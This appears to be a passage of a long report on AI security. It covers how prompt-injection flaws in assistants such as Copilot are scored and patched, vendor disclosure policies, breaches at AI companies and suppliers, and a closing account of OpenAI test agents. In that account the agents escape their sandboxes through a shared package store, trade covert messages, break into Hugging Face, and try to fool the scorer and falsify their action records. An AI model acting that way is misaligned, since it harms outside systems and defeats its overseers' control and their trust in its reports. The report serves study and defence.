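With the NVD's values, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The formula leaves out the multiplier of 1.08 when scope is unchanged, so the score is 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5 and is rated "high" rather than "critical". Scope accounts for more of the difference than integrity. If Microsoft had marked only the scope differently, its score would have been 8.2.

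The disagreement about scope is hard to settle for an AI assistant. Copilot and the employee's mailbox could count as one system, since Copilot is supposed to read the mailbox, or the mailbox could count as a separate resource that a flaw in Copilot put at risk. Microsoft itself marked the scope of the Copilot Studio flaw as unchanged and scored the flaw 7.5, using the same base values that the NVD had chosen for EchoLeak.

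Small differences in how an attack works also affect severity scores. Microsoft gave the June 2026 flaw a score of 6.5, citing the click that the attack required, while Varonis, whose researchers found the flaw, called it critical. If the Copilot Studio attack had also required a click, its score would have dropped from 7.5 to 6.5. Yet an employee might well click on a link that appears to lead to a familiar Microsoft service.

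### What the score leaves out

According to FIRST, the nonprofit that owns the scoring system, the base score represents qualities of a vulnerability that are "constant over time and across user environments". The MCP bug in Claude Code fits this description well, because a malicious project would have worked in much the same way on every unpatched copy.

A model's behaviour can vary. The same injected email may succeed once and fail the next time, but assessors can only mark an attack's complexity as low or high, so an injection that works on 5% of attempts could get the same score as one that always works. A vendor may also replace the model behind an application without changing the application, and an old injection may stop working or one that used to fail may start to succeed.

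Like the jailbreak scale, the base score doesn't reflect differences between customers' deployments. The scoring system has optional "environmental" values for these differences, but the vendor can't fill them in for every customer, and news reports usually quote only the base score.

Finally, the score covers only the reported route, not the variants that remain after a fix. Programmers can often trace an ordinary bug to a faulty line and check for similar lines elsewhere. For AI agents, how to determine whether vulnerabilities generalise is an open research question, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks does score breadth separately.

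The base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw either. In the CVE records for both Copilot flaws, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, separately reports no known exploitation but says attackers could automate the attack. For someone deciding what to repair first, those two facts may matter more than the difference between 7.5 and 9.3.

### Whether anyone can patch prompt injection

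Both CVE records classify the Copilot flaws as failures to neutralise "special elements" in text. The category suits older bugs such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field such as a website's search box and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by marking which parts of a query are data, so that the database never executes them.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models offer no protection equivalent to the one databases have against SQL injection. A database processes commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can train the model to prioritize their own instructions, or they can label outside text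 as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions hidden in that text. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

The NCSC article compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable". It advises assuming that an attacker may control the model and limiting what the model can do. For example, it recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then open confidential files, because the stranger can't open them.

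This would block EchoLeak however easily the model was deceived, but it would make Copilot much less useful. Employees want an assistant that can read a customer's email and look up the order in the company's records. The dispute over whether prompt injection is "patchable" is therefore partly about what a product is for. A vendor can guarantee that an assistant won't leak data if it has no way to send data out, but no one can yet guarantee this for an assistant that reads strangers' messages, has access to private files and sends replies unsupervised.

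#### Fixes for particular attacks

A patch for an AI product can be narrow, as a 2025 attack on Copilot Studio shows. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that Microsoft issued a fix within two months of being told about the attack, and that the researchers' injections then stopped working. Their tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier to filter out similar text, though Microsoft did not explain the fix in detail. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier is more flexible than a list, but it can also miss new wording.

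Researchers have continued to find flaws in the Copilot family. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists one that Microsoft patched in August, after the Copilot Studio flaw of January 2026 and the one-click attack of June. The August flaw let attackers steal data through a specially written link, and Varonis's researchers learned of it by questioning Copilot. Together, these flaws show that fixing one route of attack leaves others to be found. They don't show that the earlier patches failed, because they affected several products and used different routes.

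#### Measuring how often injections work

In January 2025, NIST's AI testing centre, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes its experiments on prompt injection against agents, which it calls "agent hijacking". The testers found that a single attempt understates the danger. When they repeated their attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers.

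The rise is smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. With a 57% chance of success each time, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some attacks worked readily while others kept failing. Repetition therefore helps an attacker most when the model is already somewhat susceptible to that attack. The models in these tests are now old, so the percentages do not describe current products.

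A much larger test took place in 2026, in a competition that Gray Swan designed with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 advanced models, and that some attacks succeeded against each model. Competitors had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, which is a realistic goal because users often see only an agent's final answer.

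Every model failed at least once, but failures may still be rare. The competition averaged about 21,000 attacks per model, so even a model that resisted 99.9% of them would have failed about 21 times. Some models are also more vulnerable than others. In its account of the competition, CAISI mentions an earlier evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable than leading American ones. Developers can evidently make injections less likely to succeed.

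But the competition supports the NCSC's argument that some risk will remain. A rare failure may be tolerable in an agent that summarises newsletters but not in one that can transfer money. David C likewise says that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Which flaws vendors agree to hear about

A vendor's disclosure policy partly determines whether a reported prompt injection gets a CVE, earns a bug bounty or receives no reply. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the policies of 264 AI vendors. The researchers took the companies from product lists by the research firm Gartner and searched each company's website and the main bug bounty platforms for a policy.

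The researchers found that 96 companies, or 36%, had no public way to report a vulnerability. About 40% ran bug bounties, and another 16% had a formal programme without payment. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers analysed those policies in detail and used archived versions to trace 205 changes to them between 2018 and 2025.

Companies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities were much readier to accept reports about access to data than reports about what a model says:

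| Subject of the report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages cover only companies that mention the subject. Just ten of the 264 companies explicitly accepted reports of prompt injection, so the 71% figure does not apply to AI vendors as a whole. With such small numbers, a few policy changes could alter the percentages considerably.

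The most common reason vendors gave for excluding a subject, cited by eight of them, was that the reporter could not demonstrate enough impact. Seven described the behaviour as expected of a model, five said they could not reproduce it reliably, and two said they could not patch it. Google said it excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a sensible reason to handle jailbreaks separately from flaws that expose other customers, but it does not justify having no channel for them. Google itself directs such reports to a separate programme for abuse risks.

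Of 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less, so the payments don't suggest that vendors regard AI flaws as trivial.

Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into 46 that are proactive about AI vulnerabilities, 115 that are silent and 103 that are restrictive. Most of the restrictive vendors have no reporting channel, and they may not have considered AI vulnerabilities at all rather than deliberately refused reports about them.

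#### How the policies compare with real incidents

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which they could link to 47 of the vendors. The policies and academic papers tended to focus on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents involved unsafe content. Vendors tended to clarify their policies only after the problems had appeared in research and public incidents.

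The sources partly explain this mismatch. Journalists and users supply many of the database's cases, and they are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a data leak. If researchers report a flaw like EchoLeak and the vendor fixes it before anyone exploits it, the flaw may never lead to an incident with victims. The database also covers harms such as discrimination, which a bug bounty isn't meant to handle. The comparison is better evidence that vendors need a second channel for reporting harmful content than that they should stop looking for technical flaws.

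The incidents covered run to December 2024 and the policies to August 2025. Some vendors have since changed their approach. Anthropic, for example, opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### What the vendor and the customer have to do

The vendor has to repair the flaw and test whether close variants of the attack still work. If the flaw involved prompt injection, a new classifier alone is a weak repair. Blocking the route the data left by, or requiring the user's approval for the action, protects against injections nobody has thought of yet. The vendor should also search its logs for earlier exploitation, because customers of a hosted service often can't do this themselves.

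Customers have to install the fix themselves if the software runs on their own computers and does not update automatically. The same applies to older kinds of software used with AI systems, such as the package server whose flaw OpenAI's models exploited in 2026. Donenfeld and Vanunu also advise programmers to inspect a project's settings folders before opening the project, and to review changes to those files as carefully as changes to code.

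Updating Claude Code does not protect an API key that has already been stolen, so anyone who opened a suspicious project in a vulnerable version should cancel the key and create a new one. If the project could have run commands, they should also have the computer examined, because an attacker may have installed something that survives the update.

Customers have no patch to install for hosted products such as Copilot, but they usually control what an agent can access. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC New Zealand, 2026), which several governments issued jointly in May, covers how to design, deploy and operate agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's NCSC urged organisations in August to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls.

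For an office assistant, this could mean removing access to files it doesn't need. David C also recommends logging what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls. Attackers often need several tries before an injection works, so a series of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack.

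## Corporate breaches: intrusions into AI companies and their suppliers

In a corporate breach, an intruder attacks computers that belong to the AI vendor or one of its suppliers, and may never send the model a prompt. Customers can therefore do much less about it than about a product flaw, where they can often limit the damage by installing an update or restricting what an agent can reach. Most of the known methods of entry would work just as well against a bank or a retailer, and AI companies differ from these mainly in what they could lose.

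### Routes into an AI company

Stolen credentials are the simplest route into a company, because an intruder with a valid password, login cookie or key looks like the employee or program it belongs to. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine AI developer platforms disclosed incidents in October 2026. Three of them (Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI) traced their incidents to credentials, and Zeabur is shutting down because of its incident.

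Intruders can also get in through a supplier, which may be easier to breach than the AI company itself. AI companies hire outside firms to analyse web traffic, evaluate models or run them on rented machines, and each firm holds some data or an access key.

Attackers can also poison a dependency, a package of other people's code that a program relies on. Programmers' tools download these packages automatically, so malicious code in a popular one can run inside every company that installs it. In 2026 this happened to OpenAI through a package from TanStack, a widely used set of web programming tools. The attack affected OpenAI's signing keys, which computers use to check that an app really comes from the company. A thief with those keys might be able to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports no sign of such malware and no effect on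 passwords or API keys. The company still had to re-sign all its apps, and Mac users had to update theirs by 12 June. OpenAI had already replaced the signing material for its Mac apps as a precaution after attackers compromised Axios, a programming library.

Finally, a company may leave storage open. A database that accepts connections from anyone on the internet needs no breaking into, only finding.

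### What an AI company has to lose

| What an intruder takes | What it is useful for | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Running the model without the vendor's classifiers, monitoring or account checks | Nothing, once a copy has left |
| Access to an unreleased model | Using abilities the vendor has withheld from the public | It can cut off access, but the intruder keeps any output |
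| Users' conversations | Blackmail, fraud, and any passwords that users pasted in | Users can change the passwords but not the rest |
| Training data | Saving a competitor the cost of collecting it; exposing people who appear in it | Very little |
| Source code and research notes | Copying methods; looking for flaws | It can fix the flaws |
| Customers' keys | Running models at the customers' expense; reaching the customers' own systems | It can cancel the keys |

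Model weights are the most valuable item for many intruders, but they are large files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the company caps outgoing traffic from those servers at ten megabits per second, copying takes about nine days, which gives staff far more time to notice. A cap does not protect a page of research notes, which an intruder can copy in an instant or just read.

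Stealing a model's weights also differs from using the model without authorisation, because someone with the weights can run it indefinitely, given enough computing power. An intruder who gets into an account can use the model only while the vendor hosts it and the account works.

Conversations are sensitive because people tell chatbots about their health, their employers and their legal troubles. Removing the names helps only partly, since a reader may still be able to identify the author from the details.

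Many of the thieves in the autumn of 2026 were after customers' keys. Criminals use them for "LLMjacking", which means running models on a victim's account and often reselling the access. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes further key thefts in November. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen keys to one vendor's breach and found that someone had tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. One was later used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before its owner disabled it. Google's Mandiant has seen fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a day and totals of up to $1 million, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

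### Intrusions into the companies themselves

In 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, and stole details of how it designs its AI. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024). The New York Times based its story on two people it spoke to, and did not report how the hacker got in.

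OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that this was because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* adds that the executives did not tell law enforcement either, because they considered the incident limited. OpenAI told Jackson's outlet, TechRepublic, that it had fixed the underlying problem.

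That reasoning makes sense if disclosure is meant to let people protect themselves, since no customer needed to change a password. It is weaker if governments have an interest in who obtains the designs of advanced AI. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did.

In a more recent case that went further into the company, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got into OpenAI's user forum in the summer of 2026 through a flaw in an outdated image-processing component. The component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software did not include the fix. A configuration mistake in OpenAI's login system then let the researchers take over an employee's account and reach the company's internal code. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, cites Wall Street Journal sources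 who said the code contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". Hacktron reported the problem itself, and OpenAI released a patch within 14 hours. Deutscher dates the intrusion to June, but Hacktron's own account, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), gives 25 July.

The 2023 hacker reportedly got no further than the forum, whereas Hacktron used a forum to reach the code. For a company with this much to protect, separating minor systems from important ones can matter more than securing the minor ones.

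In October, Cathedral, another security startup, used AI agents to find ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. The exposed material included meeting notes, Slack messages and details of pay and job offers. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

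An intrusion by a researcher counts as a breach if the company did not permit it. A company that runs a bug bounty agrees in advance to certain kinds of test, so a researcher who stays within its rules has not committed a breach. With or without permission, the company has to make the same repairs and check whether an attacker has already got in the same way.

### Breaches at suppliers

#### Mixpanel, November 2025

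OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how developers used its programming interface. Attackers used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's systems, and Mixpanel detected the message on 8 November, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). The attackers exported a dataset that included names, email addresses and approximate locations. Such data is mostly useful for writing more convincing phishing messages.

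OpenAI received a copy of the affected dataset on 25 November and published a notice the next day. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* quotes the company as saying, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." OpenAI said the attackers got no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details. The original notice mentioned only API users. On 19 December the company added that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to its developer site. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the company had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

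The sentence about OpenAI's systems is accurate, and it helps investigators know where to look for the security flaw. It is less reassuring to users, because they gave their details to OpenAI, which chose Mixpanel and decided what to send it.

#### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Members of a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced its restricted release, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices. Fortune reports that other hackers had taken that information from Mercor, an AI training startup. The breach at Mercor thus made it easier to misuse the contractor's access.

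The case became public because someone told Bloomberg about it and gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. The group had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained the weights of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could still end the group's access. But Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability, and for a time that restriction depended on the security of a contractor's login.

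#### Fireworks AI, October 2026

The two worst supplier compromises of 2026 involved LiteLLM and Fireworks AI. The larger was LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program send requests to many AI models. Attackers used a poisoned security scanner to compromise the package, which then exposed the cloud keys of companies that installed it. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports more than 2,500 affected organisations. The breaches at Fireworks AI had fewer known victims, but the intruders took material more specific to AI companies, including users' conversations and parts of models.

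Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 corporate customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. On 23 October attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted its development machines, and the next day they used the provider to reach those machines. The second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

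The intruders took "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal links this loss to the first breach, but KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) links it to the second. This is the closest of these cases to weight theft. How serious it is depends on which parts of the models were missing. A model generally doesn't work without all its layers, though a thief might rebuild a small missing part by training. Fireworks also runs many open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the main loss may be the changes customers had made to them.

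Several customers then had incidents of their own, which David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describes:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts never went off.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key. The key opened a store of records of what coding agents had done. Those records contained other credentials, which an attacker used to tamper with a copy of a Claude Code extension that Cursor distributed.
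- Notion, which makes workplace software, had sent Fireworks transcripts of users' AI chats for analysis.

KIberblick reports that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain Notion's data, and that Notion learned only during the investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Less than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) calls the event "not a breach of our systems", much as OpenAI had described an incident a year earlier. A promise to delete data protects users only if the supplier honors it, and a customer usually can't check. Not sending the data would have protected it regardless of what Fireworks did.

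### Accidental exposure

In an accidental exposure, a company makes private information available by mistake. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open over the internet without a password (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*). The database contained users' chat histories, secret keys and technical logs. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, but only the company's own records could show whether someone else had copied the contents first. If someone had, the exposure would also have been a breach.

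Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours in the spring of 2026. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* calls this a breach, although nobody broke in. It also describes how OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, briefly offered some customers a menu of unreleased models. Developers who noticed could use the menu to try GPT-5.5 early, but no weights left the company.

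Labeling an incident an intrusion or an accidental publication affects what investigators do next. After an intrusion, they have to find out how the intruder got in and look for anything the intruder left behind. After an accidental publication, they already know how the material got out, so their main task is to find out who downloaded it and prevent the same mistake in the next release.

### How far the attackers relied on AI

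The methods described for the DeepSeek, Mixpanel and Mythos cases required no knowledge of how AI models work. Wiz found an open database, attackers deceived someone at Mixpanel with a text message, and the forum members used a contractor's login and a good guess. An ordinary security team could have prevented all three incidents with standard measures.

AI helped in some of the later cases. Hacktron's first attempt against OpenAI's forum, developed with Claude Opus 4.8, failed, but its researchers succeeded with the newly released Claude Opus 5. Three of the nine platforms in Read and McCarthy's count, including Fireworks, reported signs of an attack by a "swarm" of AI agents. Vendors had disclosed another 20 related incidents by 23 November, according to *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026). Both articles come from Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks. Many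 of the victims were still investigating in October.

Even so, the agents mostly seem to have looked for familiar weaknesses, such as stolen keys and old software. AI lets attackers check far more companies for these weaknesses in a short time. The fix for an outdated component is still to replace it, but a company that used to have months to do so may now have days.

### Responding to a breach

The company first has to contain the intrusion by closing the route the intruder used and shutting them out of every machine they reached. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the company fixed the flaw, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and told the police. If the intruder came through a supplier, the company also has to cut that supplier off. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning after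 the first warning. David advises companies to practise disconnecting suppliers, and to limit in advance what each supplier's key can access and where it can be used from.

Deleting data too soon after a breach may destroy the only record of what was exposed, so a company should first save a copy for the investigators. Two days after the warning, Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks, before it knew that the intruders might have taken customers' chats. Fireworks could still identify the affected dataset on 8 November.

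Rotating credentials means cancelling every password, key and login session the intruder could have seen and issuing new ones. Speed matters because the thieves in Read and McCarthy's cases tested stolen keys within half an hour. There are often more credentials to replace than expected, because people leave keys in chats, code and logs. Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into its AI. Cursor's experience shows what can happen when a supplier has access to such credentials.

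Investigators then establish what the intruder read, copied or changed. Stolen credentials make this difficult because the intruder's activity appears in the logs as a legitimate user's permitted actions. Early statements about the damage are therefore provisional. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain synthetic test data and no customer data. Four days later, Fireworks said the intruders might have accessed customer data too.

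Whatever the law requires, the people affected need to know what was taken and what they can do about it. When the breach is at a supplier, the news has to pass through several companies before it reaches them. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset 17 days after detecting its breach. Notion's users heard on 9 November, 34 days after Fireworks discovered the first breach and 16 days after the second.

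Retraining the model can help against a jailbreak, but it is irrelevant to almost all corporate breaches. Training changes how a model answers prompts, and a thief who copies a customer database doesn't prompt the model. If an intruder altered the training data or the weights, however, they might have planted a hidden behaviour, and the company would have to return to a clean copy or train again.

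Retraining doesn't help with stolen weights either, because the thief still has the old model. A company can cancel a key because its own servers check it, but weights are numbers in a file that work on any suitable computer without contacting the vendor. In March 2023, someone posted a download link for LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Copies spread within days, and Meta could ask websites to take them down but could not delete them from people's computers. If thieves obtained a model with dangerous abilities, the vendor could tell the police, warn the people most at risk, and tell defenders what the model can do so that they could prepare for attackers who have it without its safeguards.

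## Models that broke out of a test: OpenAI and Hugging Face

The intruders in a corporate breach are people, even when AI agents do much of the work. In a model-initiated action, a model working on a task set by a person enters or damages a system that nobody meant it to touch. An agent that takes over its own developer's server counts, because the definition doesn't require an outside victim.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets. This is the best-documented case, and it is much larger than the Claude break-ins during tests. The agents were supposed to be taking a test, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

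### Warnings from May to July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual classifiers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with reduced safeguards.

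Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared Artifactory, the internal store from which agents could install software packages, and OpenAI had given the agents the same credentials for it.

The agents first misused Artifactory during training, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

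On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, so it continued.

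Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Responders then discovered the takeover, took the service offline and rebuilt it. They removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the vulnerable routes they knew about. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been communicating with each other on a significant scale. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July with a repaired Artifactory, but the agents were just as persistent and still shared a service.

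### The attack and its discovery

On 8 July, agents reached the public internet again and set up a new message board in Artifactory. Some guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, using exposed credentials and flaws they had found in those systems. They ran commands on 41 production machines that process datasets, took full control of at least one underlying server, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private files from CyberGym, a similar hacking benchmark. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked servers) in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they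 had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time. Outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs away from other companies. Strict classifiers are known to block harmless requests, and here they hampered Hugging Face's investigation of an attack by agents that had no such classifiers.

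On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to Artifactory. By then, agents in ExploitGym runs were attacking OpenAI's own research cluster. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement on 21 July.

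### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

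OpenAI's report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR reached a different conclusion about their main motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and reject any they had not captured through the specified vulnerability.

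So the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, and others tried to falsify the record of their actions. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to get round, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

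METR's explanation fits the evidence better because agents that could calculate the flags had little reason to steal them. Some agents may still have been searching for a legitimate solution.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. METR attributes their participation to a belief that the research would help the group and a general inclination to help other agents. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to an excerpt quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

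The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. METR warns that the model made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says it noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong wanted the researchers to have access closer to what US transport accident investigators get.

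### Reward hacking and persistence

Reward hacking is trying to get a high score without doing the task that the score is supposed to measure. It arises when developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the grader can't tell a cheat from an honest solution, training makes cheating more likely too.

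OpenAI gives an example from the training that preceded the July attack. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code, although it could send the library inputs and compare the results. It found a way into the environment that held the original and copied the code into its answer. The answer matched exactly, so the agent received a reward, and training made similar behaviour more likely.

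OpenAI reviewed past training and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of these runs, agents also became more likely to probe the computers around them, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

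The agents brought habits from training to the test, and the evaluation itself did not change the models. The research model had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available.

Persistence made these habits more dangerous, because an agent that keeps working after the permitted methods have failed has only forbidden ones left to try. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to find the board the longer OpenAI allowed them to work.

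The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, regardless of how the agent got it, so some tasks counted as solved may have been impossible by the intended route.

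Reward hacking doesn't fully explain the agents' cooperation. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help others. One agent tried something that might crash its machine irrecoverably, and it was not heard from again. Many of these agents had little time left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but they also had nothing to gain. OpenAI believes the tendency grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which rewarded agents for working together. The agents then applied the same behaviour to strangers' notes in a package store.

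### A failure of containment, alignment or both

The case looks like a containment failure if the main question is how the agents got out. OpenAI gave agents skilled at hacking access to a shared service, which they used to escape in May and again in July. Stronger isolation would have kept them away from Hugging Face, whatever they were inclined to do.

The incident looks like an alignment failure if the question is why the agents attacked anyone. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. The agents' instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability, and they discussed this restriction at length while looking for ways around it. A trustworthy human tester who found a hole in the sandbox would have reported it.

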